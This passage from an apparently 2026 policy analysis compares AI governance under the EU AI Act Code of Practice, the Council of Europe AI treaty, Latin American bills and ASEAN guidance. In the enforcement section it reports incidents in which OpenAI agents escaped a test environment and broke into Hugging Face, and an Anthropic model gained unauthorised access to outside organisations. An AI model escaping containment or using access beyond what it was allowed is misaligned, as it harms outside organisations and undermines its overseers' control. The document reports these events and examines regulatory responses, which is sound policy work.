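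The drafters' recitals (the explanatory passages before the commitments) contain most of a defence of self-set tiers, though not a direct one. The drafters write that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", so they ask companies to use the state of the art or show that another method works at least as well. A fixed test written in 2025 would probably have been out of date within a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the chapter already sets a minimum standard far beyond industry practice. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also points to a 60-member scientific panel and to the AI Office's guidance on how companies evaluate their models.

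This answer works well for testing methods but less well for acceptable risk. Better science can show how likely a model is to help someone kill a thousand people, but not what likelihood the public should accept. Legislators could set that limit and leave the testing methods to experts. The AI Office might gradually establish a limit by rejecting justifications it finds too weak, though nothing requires it to publish one that applies to all companies.

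Virkkunen has at least once gone further than the Code. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her view that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. OpenAI had done almost exactly that a month earlier by releasing Astra, the model it rated "Critical" for cyberattacks. The Code allows such a release if the company can justify its claim that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

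### What changed between the drafts

The drafters published three drafts before the final Code. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared in November 2024, and its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025. The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final Code has ten. It also no longer contained the key performance indicators that the AI Office could have used to measure compliance.

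Most of the reduction from 16 commitments to ten came from merging them. Outside assessment, for example, was a separate commitment and is now in an appendix, where it is still compulsory. The final text weakens whistleblower protection more. The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. Non-retaliation is now one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture", although EU whistleblower law still applies.

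The sharpest dispute was over which risks companies must assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but by the third draft assessing it was no longer compulsory. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that the drafters were narrowing the Act. It argued that once a model meets the legal test for systemic risk, the developer must assess any systemic risk to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and that the Code should not add a further test of severity.

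*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that a broader list would also have created more uncertainty for developers and made their costs harder to calculate. It finds that the final categories largely reflect traditional AI safety concerns and hardly mention fundamental rights outside the entry on manipulation.

The final text is a partial compromise. Companies cannot leave out the four compulsory systemic risks. When they look for others, they must consider all five areas, whose examples include discrimination and privacy, but they decide whether any further risk they find is systemic.

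This reverses the usual direction of localisation. The Act already had a broad European idea of risk that included fundamental rights, but the drafters' compulsory list of risks, written "taking into account international approaches", is much closer to what frontier developers had been testing for. The EU strengthened the international norm on severe risks, and in doing so gave less weight to fundamental rights.

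It is harder to establish who secured which change. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* credits feedback from "stakeholders" and mentions workshops for providers alongside the general survey and working groups. Developers probably had influence, since they had a channel of their own, but this does not show that their lobbying caused any particular cut.

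### Who signed

The Code had 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

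The list has since shrunk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, and the Commission listed 21 at the beginning of August. Eight names had gone and one was new. None of the eight was a frontier developer, so the change makes little difference to severe risks. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu were still absent from the Commission's September list.

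Eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments have signed the whole Code, and another, xAI, has signed one chapter. As of December 2025, Mistral, one of the eight, had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, but as a signatory of the Code it must give the AI Office one for any model with systemic risk.

Meta and DeepSeek must still comply with the Act even if they refuse to sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that non-signatories must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing is probably cheaper for a company that already does most of what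 the Code asks.

### The powers and the fine

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can request documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission had adopted the detailed procedure on 20 July, including rules on accessing models through their programming interfaces.

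The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 5 per cent of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

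A fine of three per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales. A large developer might prefer to risk the fine if it expected a long delay to cost more. An order to take the model off the EU market would be a more serious threat, since the company could lose its European revenue for as long as the order lasted. It could still sell the model elsewhere, though.

The AI Office has few staff for this work. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reported a new team of 38 just before enforcement began. A study by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

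### The first requests, and a dispute about testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

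A request of this kind is an early step in an investigation and does not imply a breach. But the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and can follow up with its own evaluation of the model.

A harder test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In mid-October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, officials had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

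Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research and development, and the companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

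Article 55 gives the Commission a reasonable case, because it covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The Code's list of warning signs, which includes autonomous operation and collusion between AI models, also fits what happened. *Regulating AI Agents* considers these two signs closely relevant to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

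However, the official's interpretation also weakens the Code. Under both Clause IV of the Seoul text and the Code, a company is supposed to stop developing a model if it cannot make the risk acceptable. If the Commission does not apply the rules during testing, it will learn whether a company should have stopped only after the model has escaped or gone on sale. The Commission could then enforce the duty to halt deployment, but the duty to halt development would still depend mostly on the company's good faith.

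By early December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it planned to do so against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission itself confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received those replies on 24 November and had fined neither company.

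### The Digital Omnibus and American pressure

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends several digital laws. The National Law Review reported that it came into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postpones the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. For stand-alone uses, such as screening job applicants, the date moves from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, it moves from August 2027 to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also prohibits AI practices that produce intimate content without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material.

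The delay mainly helps the companies that build and use high-risk products. Lawfare found that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on the original date. The delay therefore gave more time to a European employer using an AI hiring tool, but not to the American company that trained the underlying model.

That weakens the theory that the EU has been giving way to Washington, although the US government did apply pressure. Bertuzzi reported that when the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. President Trump has since accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension.

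None of this establishes that the pressure slowed enforcement. The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, and its first known targets in the agent cases are two of the most prominent American developers. The possible delay to January has simpler explanations: the replies arrived only in late November, the legal question is difficult and the team is small. Pressure could still have had effects that outsiders cannot easily see, such as leading officials to request information instead of immediately opening an investigation. Stronger evidence of American influence would be the Commission dropping a strong case during a trade dispute, or fining a European developer for something it had tolerated from an American one.

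## Joining a treaty or copying European law: the Council of Europe and Latin America

A government outside the EU that wants European-style AI rules can join a treaty whose wording others have settled, or borrow from EU law in its own statute. In Latin America, Uruguay signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2025, and Brazil, Chile and Peru have used the EU's risk categories in national laws and bills.

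### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each party (a state that has ratified it, or the EU) must keep activities throughout the life of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also protect privacy and equality and provide for transparency, oversight and accountability, but they choose which laws or administrative measures to use.

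If a welfare agency in Montevideo used an AI system to flag suspicious benefit claims, Article 16 would require Uruguay to have measures for assessing, reducing, monitoring and documenting the risks to claimants' rights, and for testing the system before first use "where appropriate". Article 14 would require Uruguay to give claimants enough information to contest a refusal and an authority to complain to. An independent body with adequate powers and resources would oversee compliance.

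The treaty has no equivalent of clause IV of the Seoul commitments, the promise to halt. The closest provision obliges each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could make that assessment without banning anything. The treaty did not dilute the Seoul text, because the Council's ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies' promises became public, and its drafters were working from human rights law.

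### Private companies and national security

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change it at any time.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, as will the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them. That option could let a party hold a private bank's lending model to looser rules than a ministry's, as long as the party still addressed the risks and respected its existing human rights obligations.

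National security has a broader exemption. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. An intelligence service could therefore use a frontier model to sift intercepted calls without the safeguards the treaty would require of a welfare office using the same model.

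Research and development is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception would plausibly cover a test in which an AI agent breaks into an outside company and reads personal data. Lawyers disagree about how the AI Act applies to this kind of incident. But the treaty would only require a government to have suitable measures in place, and would impose no direct obligations on the developer.

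### Who negotiated it and who can join

The EU and all 46 members of the Council of Europe took part in the drafting, along with eleven other states. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists these as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Five of the eleven are Latin American. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that none is from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee only in 2025, when the text was already final.

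States that took part in the negotiations, such as Peru, can sign the treaty now. Others, including Ghana, Brazil and Chile, must wait until it enters into force and then need an invitation, which requires the consent of every party. But by late October 2026, Uruguay was the only one of the five Latin American negotiators to have signed.

As a party, Uruguay would help fund and have a voice in the Conference of the Parties, the forum that monitors and interprets the treaty. Amendments need the approval of the Council's Committee of Ministers, where Uruguay has no seat. They then take effect only once every party has accepted them, so Uruguay could block a change but not push one through. It could also leave with little more than three months' notice. Formally, then, a small state gives up fairly little autonomy by joining, even though Europeans dominated the drafting.

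### Many signatures, one ratification

Twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a Council of Europe ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

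The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council. The EU's ratification counts as one of the five, but the EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four still needed must come from member states. Even if all four had arrived on 15 December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027, because it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

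Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's analysis of the delay. He calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but governments have so far mostly used it to signal their support. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, a legal review or new domestic rules. It would also create the Conference of the Parties, a forum some governments may not want because it could gradually narrow their choices.

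Slow procedure probably explains much of this. Two years is not long for a treaty, and the African Union's cybersecurity convention still had too few ratifications to take effect after seven years. Fear of the Conference is a weaker explanation, because the Conference can make recommendations but cannot fine anyone. Signing does have some legal effect, since under the general law of treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

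The EU could ratify first because the AI Act already covered most of what the treaty requires. The treaty has no risk tiers, no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models and no fines, so a government that joins takes on broad aims similar to the Act's but still has to write the rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, therefore exaggerated the Act's reach when the EU signed the treaty in 2024. She announced that the Act "goes global", Eunews reported.

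Uruguay already has some of those rules. It belongs to the Council's data protection convention and ratified the modernised version in 2021, according to El País' *La era de la tecnología digital y el ecosistema de la data*. Its data protection law also lets people contest automated assessments of them. In November, Magni (2026) reported in *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial* that President Yamandú Orsi would sign a decree on AI in public administration. Under the draft, the government's digital agency, Agesic, would open channels for questions and complaints. This is close to what Article 14 requires, though Uruguay may well have wanted such channels without the treaty.

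### What Brazil, Chile and Peru borrowed

Latin America has no regional body that can pass AI laws binding on companies. Its governments have issued declarations at summits held with UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank. In the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, they endorsed principles from UNESCO's Recommendation and agreed to work towards a regional council on AI. The Montevideo Declaration of October 2024 came with a road map covering regulation, jobs, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. The two declarations are not legally binding and do not use the EU's risk tiers.

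The AI Act's risk tiers appear in national texts. The Act prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes demanding duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, it mainly requires disclosure that they are AI, and it leaves most other systems unregulated.

| Text | Similar to the EU's tiers | Local additions | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
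| Brazil: Bill 2338 of 2023 | Bans on "excessive risk" uses and impact assessments for high-risk ones | Payment for creators whose works train commercial systems; a network of sector regulators under the data protection authority | The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies |
| Chile: government bill of May 2024 | Four tiers, from unacceptable risk to no evident risk | A copyright exception for data mining, in the version the government introduced | The Chamber of Deputies passed it in 2025 and sent it to the Senate |
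| Peru: Law 31814 of 2023 and its 2025 regulation | Separate rules for prohibited and high-risk uses, in the regulation | An explicit aim of economic and social development; different deadlines for different sectors | Law since July 2023, with the regulation following in September 2025 |

Peru legislated first, almost a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, although the Commission's proposal had been public since 2021. The Peruvian law is short and consists mostly of principles, so the risk categories came later, in its implementing regulation. Schwab and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Brazil and Chile "are legislating".

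Brazil's bill comes closest to localisation in Acharya's sense. Its drafters grafted the European tiers onto an existing institution, the data protection authority, and added a payment rule that Brazilian artists and publishers had campaigned for. Chile's government, by contrast, proposed a copyright rule that would let developers mine published works without paying. The two governments borrowed the same tiers but disagreed on who should gain from the training data, which is decent evidence that neither simply copied the AI Act.

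Rules that look suitable may still fail in practice. Okolo and Raji cite critics who warn that European rules assume social norms, economic conditions and enforcement capacity that many poorer countries do not have. For example, an impact assessment is of little use if the regulator has no staff to read it.

These texts took over most of the AI Act's structure for governing particular uses but much less of its regime for the most capable models. Brazil's Senate did include duties for general-purpose systems with systemic risk, but its vote alone did not make them law. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they mapped outside the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. Without such evaluations, a government cannot tell when a model has reached a dangerous threshold, so a duty to halt would have no reliable trigger.

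Latin American legislators may increasingly borrow from each other. In March 2026, members of parliament from at least nine countries met in Montevideo and created a network to exchange experience on digital policy, as la diaria's *Algoritmos, democracia y niñez* reports.

### Whether EU rules spread without copying

Countries might not need to copy EU rules if companies followed them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". A global company may find it cheaper to apply the EU's rules to all its customers than to run a separate system for Europe. The standard example is the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt their databases and consent systems to comply with it, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other markets.

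Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that this will happen with most AI rules, because a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Iradukunda (2025), whom they also cite, argues, however, that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so the Code would become the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it.

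The AI Act imposes documentation duties, such as the requirement to inform the firms that build products on a model. An American developer that supplies the same model to a bank in Lisbon and a bank in São Paulo could send the Lisbon bank the full file and the São Paulo bank a two-page summary. Maintaining both versions would cost almost nothing.

Sending São Paulo the full file would also take almost no effort, so Christoph's argument shows only that the developer can withhold it. The developer might do so to protect trade secrets or avoid putting known weaknesses in writing. Brazil will still get some documents, such as the training data summary that EU law requires developers to publish, but not the confidential Model Report to the AI Office. Christoph is probably right about the documents a regulator would most want.

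Iradukunda has the better argument about mitigation duties. For example, the Code requires the developer to reduce the risk that its model helps somebody make a biological weapon, so the developer trains the model to refuse requests for such help. That training changes the model's weights, so a user in São Paulo gets the same refusal as a user in Lisbon. To remove the refusal for Brazil, the developer would have to train, test and maintain a second version that few paying customers want.

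But many safeguards are not part of the model's weights. A separate filter may screen requests before they reach the model, or the company may check a customer's identity before giving access to risky functions. Companies can easily vary either safeguard by country. A decision to withhold a model from the EU market also need not affect Brazil.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself if the EU specifies them early enough. Iradukunda's claim covers only signatories of the Code, which do not include Meta or DeepSeek. Both argue from costs, and as Schwab and colleagues relate them, neither argument rests on observations of what companies do. Researchers could send identical requests from accounts in Lisbon and São Paulo and compare the answers. Identical answers would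 not prove that EU rules were responsible, because the developer might have added the same safeguard under its own policy.

### When copying protects a state

Copying a European rule into national law adds most where the Brussels effect is weakest. With its own documentation law, Brazil could demand the file that the developer sent only to Lisbon. Copying a duty to mitigate risks would change little while the developer sold the same safe version everywhere, but it would give Brazil a legal claim if the developer later switched off a filter for Brazilian users.

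The value of such a claim depends on the penalty behind it. The bill that Brazil's Senate passed caps fines at 50 million reais (roughly 9 million US dollars) per infringement. Chile's government proposed a maximum of 20,000 monthly tax units (around 1.4 million dollars). The EU's maximum rises with a large developer's turnover, so the two bills keep much of the European duty but weaken the penalty for breaching it. Brazil's regulator could also suspend a system, which would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

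Duties on deployers are easier to enforce. Peruvian authorities control the licence and budget of a hospital in Lima, and the health ministry can forbid the hospital to buy a model that lacks adequate documentation. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues also discuss, argues that states without frontier developers should concentrate on how organisations deploy AI, because these states have little chance of constraining its development. This advice is sound for Uruguay but may be too pessimistic for a market as large as Brazil's.

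If a state copies European law and accepts European certificates, technical standards or AI Office decisions as proof of safety, it only changes whom it depends on. Suppose Chile had accepted EU certificates for hiring software. When the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's rules for such software, Chile, which had no vote on the postponement, would have had to wait too or build its own system of checks. The arrangement could still make Chileans safer, since the AI Office sees confidential reports that no Chilean official will see, but that safety would depend on decisions in Brussels that Chile could not change.

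Countries cannot secure access to AI models by copying European law. In June 2026, the US government cut off all foreign countries from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). The cutoff included the EU, whose law other countries were copying.

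## Turning principles into voluntary guidance: ASEAN

Since February 2024, ASEAN's members have agreed on a guide to AI governance, a supplement on generative AI, a roadmap for governments and a plan for a regional safety network. All four are voluntary. In November 2026 the members also signed a binding agreement on the digital economy, but officials describe its AI provisions mainly as cooperation. ASEAN's decision-making process explains much of this reliance on voluntary guidance and cooperation.

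### How ASEAN agrees on a text

The ASEAN Charter, in force since 2008, makes consultation and consensus the normal way to make decisions, so one determined government can block a text. It also commits members not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, the same norm that led members to reject "flexible engagement" in 1998.

An ASEAN document on AI usually starts with one member state that wants it. Officials negotiate the draft, mainly in the Working Group on AI Governance and the Digital Senior Officials' Meeting. Digital ministers approve it at their annual meeting, and the most important documents then go to the heads of government.

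For example, if Malaysia proposed that AI companies must report serious incidents to a regional office, another government might object because it had no agency to handle the reports. A second might not want outsiders to know what software its police use, and a third might be seeking investment from one of the companies. Malaysia could then drop the proposal or change "must report" to "are encouraged to report". The new wording would not require the objectors to do anything, so they would have little reason to block it.

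Some of ASEAN's AI guidance is quite detailed even though it is agreed by consensus. It includes templates and case studies, probably because governments see no need to fight over details that nobody has to follow. The negotiations remove binding duties, inspections and penalties instead.

The principle of non-interference matters more after ASEAN adopts a guide than before, because a regional office that named the members ignoring the guide would be commenting on their domestic affairs. ASEAN has not given any office the job of naming such members for AI.

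### The Guide of 2024

ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It is written for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI for commercial, non-military purposes, and includes some recommendations for governments. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), called the guide a "baseline standard" for the region, but it is voluntary for both companies and governments.

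The Guide has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, robustness and reliability, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, and accountability and integrity. It then gives organisations practical advice on internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with users.

The guidance, for example, advises organisations to decide how much human involvement an AI system needs by estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. A shop in Manila that uses AI to recommend shoes can let the system run by itself, since a bad recommendation does the customer little harm. A hospital that uses AI to read chest X-rays should have a doctor make the final decision. Between these extremes, a person supervises the system and can take over when something goes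 wrong.

All four areas come from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019. Singapore also hosted the ministers' meeting that adopted the Guide. As with the UN's cyber norms, Singapore was the insider proponent, and the other members received the foreign principles in a form it had already tried at home.

The Guide places few demands on frontier developers. It focuses on what it calls traditional AI, such as systems that score loan applications or detect fraud, and leaves most generative AI for later. A company like Google could follow its advice on documentation and testing, but the Guide sets no thresholds for severe risk and includes no commitment to halt development. ASEAN adopted the Guide three months before companies made the Seoul commitments, so it cannot have diluted them.

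### One principle in two versions

The OECD's principles are a better comparison. The OECD covers robustness, security and safety in one principle, whereas ASEAN has one principle for security and safety and another for robustness and reliability. The table compares ASEAN's security and safety principle with the 2019 version of the OECD's, which was still in force while ASEAN was drafting its guidance.

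| | OECD (2019) | ASEAN (2024) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The system works properly and poses no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse | The organisation assesses the risks and reduces them as far as possible | A required result became a required effort |
| Who acts | Everyone with a role in the system, according to that role | Mostly deployers, who work with developers on security | The weight moved towards deployers |
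| Records | People can trace the data, processes and decisions behind a result | Not part of this principle; the practical advice covers record-keeping | Moved |
| Stopping | No specific mechanism | A person can step in, or the system can switch itself off, when it makes unsafe decisions | Added |
| Attacks | Digital security in general | Named attacks on AI, such as planting corrupted examples in training data | Added |

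The change of standard matters most. A self-driving car that remains unreasonably dangerous fails the OECD's test however hard its maker tried, while under ASEAN's wording the maker could say that it did everything possible to make the car safe. The shift towards deployers is easier to defend, since they are the companies that ASEAN's governments can regulate.

ASEAN's additions are useful too. The OECD added its own provision on overriding or shutting down harmful systems in May 2024, three months after ASEAN adopted the Guide.

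On balance, ASEAN localised the principle and weakened it somewhat. It kept the subject and much of the substance, and made the principle more practical for deployers. It also lowered the standard, though neither text imposed penalties.

### Pressure from Brussels

While ASEAN was preparing the Guide, the EU was promoting a stricter approach in Asia. Reuters reported in July 2023 that the EU and its member states had sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to promote rules like those in the draft AI Act. These included requiring companies to disclose AI-generated content and the copyrighted material in their training data. People close to the talks told Reuters that the response was lukewarm and that many governments preferred to wait and see.

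ASEAN's digital ministers had already agreed in February 2023 to write a guide, and they carried on with it. In October, Reuters described a confidential draft that was voluntary, asked companies to take cultural differences into account and had no category of unacceptable risk. The final Guide doesn't list any banned uses either.

This is reasonable evidence that ASEAN could turn down a powerful partner. It is weaker evidence that ASEAN was independent of outside influence in general, because the same draft had gone to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and technology executives told Reuters that they liked its lighter approach. ASEAN's governments may have reached that view on their own, since most of them wanted investment and few had a regulator ready to enforce an AI law. Because the governments and the companies wanted the same thing, the outcome doesn't show whose preferences mattered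 more. A better test would be a dispute in which ASEAN wanted something that the companies opposed.

### The generative AI supplement and the Roadmap

The digital ministers approved two more texts in January 2025. One, the Expanded Guide, covers generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. It discusses risks such as false answers, deepfakes, breaches of privacy and copyright, bias, and people treating a chatbot as if it were human.

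Most of its recommendations are for policymakers. They cover nine areas, including accountability, data, incident reporting, testing, security and research into making models safe. These areas again match those in a Singaporean text, the generative AI framework published in May 2024.

The Expanded Guide is the ASEAN text that comes closest to addressing frontier developers. It encourages governments to promote safety testing and disclosure by companies that train models, and to divide responsibility between these companies and the firms that build products on their models. For example, if a travel company in Bangkok put an American chatbot on its website, the American developer would be best placed to explain how it had tested the model, and the travel company would be best placed to check what the chatbot told customers about visas. But the Guide gives the Thai government no right to the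 developer's test results, and it doesn't recommend that the developer define an intolerable risk.

ASEAN could have included risk thresholds in its Expanded Guide. Three of its ten members, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, were among the 27 countries that agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to develop shared thresholds. The guide came out eight months later without any. The three governments may have expected the next summit to produce them, or thought that a region without frontier developers had no use for them.

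The other text, the Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, is written for governments. *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026) says the two texts together give member states "practical tools to implement responsible AI practices". A ministry in Vientiane might use the Roadmap to decide what to do first, such as training officials before drafting a law. The Roadmap places no duty on developers and would affect them only if a government acted on it.

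ASEAN addresses military AI separately, in a joint statement on cooperation issued after its defence ministers met in Penang in February 2025 (ASEAN, 2025).

### The safety network

On 26 October 2025, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe. The declaration's opening reaffirms an interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

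The network is voluntary and respects national sovereignty, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025). It will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop national and regional safeguards. The declaration names civil society groups as partners and mentions misinformation, fraud and cross-border harm, concerns that overlap only partly with the EU Code's four compulsory risks.

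The network therefore has a different job from the EU's AI Office. It could ask a developer for the confidential Model Report that the AI Office receives, but the developer could decline. The network could more realistically help its members by pooling scarce skills. Cambodia and Laos may not each be able to afford specialists in voice-cloning fraud, but they could share a team that learns from a case in one country and warns the other ten.

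Malaysia led the project. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) describes how a Malaysian government centre that works with the World Economic Forum led a feasibility study and consultations with member states. Gonzalez's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* reports that the chief executive of MyDIGITAL, the agency that hosts the centre, wanted the network to give ASEAN a "better voice on the global stage". That aim partly resembles norm subsidiarity, although none of the network's known tasks would restrain an outside power.

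The network has progressed more slowly than its supporters expected. In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) put the initial rollout in early 2026. Digital ministers endorsed the declaration in Hanoi in January 2026, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). In July, Kao promised that ASEAN would formally establish the network "within this year". By early December there was no public sign that it had done so.

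Money may be part of the problem. In their declaration, the leaders left the funding model and operating rules to ministers, and Malaysia was due to bring the ministers a formal proposal. In his January statement, Gobind named the city and the network's tasks but gave no budget or number of staff, and neither figure seems to have been published since. As host, Malaysia may pay for much of the early work, as Singapore did for cyber norms.

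A delay of under a year is normal for a new international body and does not show that members were insincere. But so far the network has only a declaration, a host and a list of tasks. It will need staff and money to be more than a symbolic adoption of AI safety.

### What the digital economy agreement adds

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. The agreement sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027, and replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

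DEFA's binding form does not show how much its AI provisions require. In September, Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade undersecretary, said that AI agreements among ASEAN's members typically fall under economic and technical cooperation, which usually means training workers. SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that DEFA's specific programmes would "have to be negotiated" once it took effect. Kao likewise spoke of cooperation on AI that would prepare for regulation.

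On this account, DEFA requires members to cooperate on AI but leaves the content of that cooperation to be decided later. A government could probably meet this duty by sending officials to meetings and joining a training scheme. It would not require anyone to test a model before release, let alone withhold one. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a policy brief from a research institute that works with ASEAN, had proposed a more ambitious role for the agreement, describing it as a chance to include AI commitments and align the region's rules with global standards.

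ASEAN's digital economy agreement lets countries that are ready start an initiative while others join later, and lets governments make exceptions for privacy, commercial confidentiality or national security, according to UA.News' *ASEAN signs first digital economy agreement*, which cites the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. This flexibility probably made the agreement possible among countries as different as Singapore and Myanmar. It could also help with safety, because four or five willing members could start sharing incident reports without waiting for all eleven.

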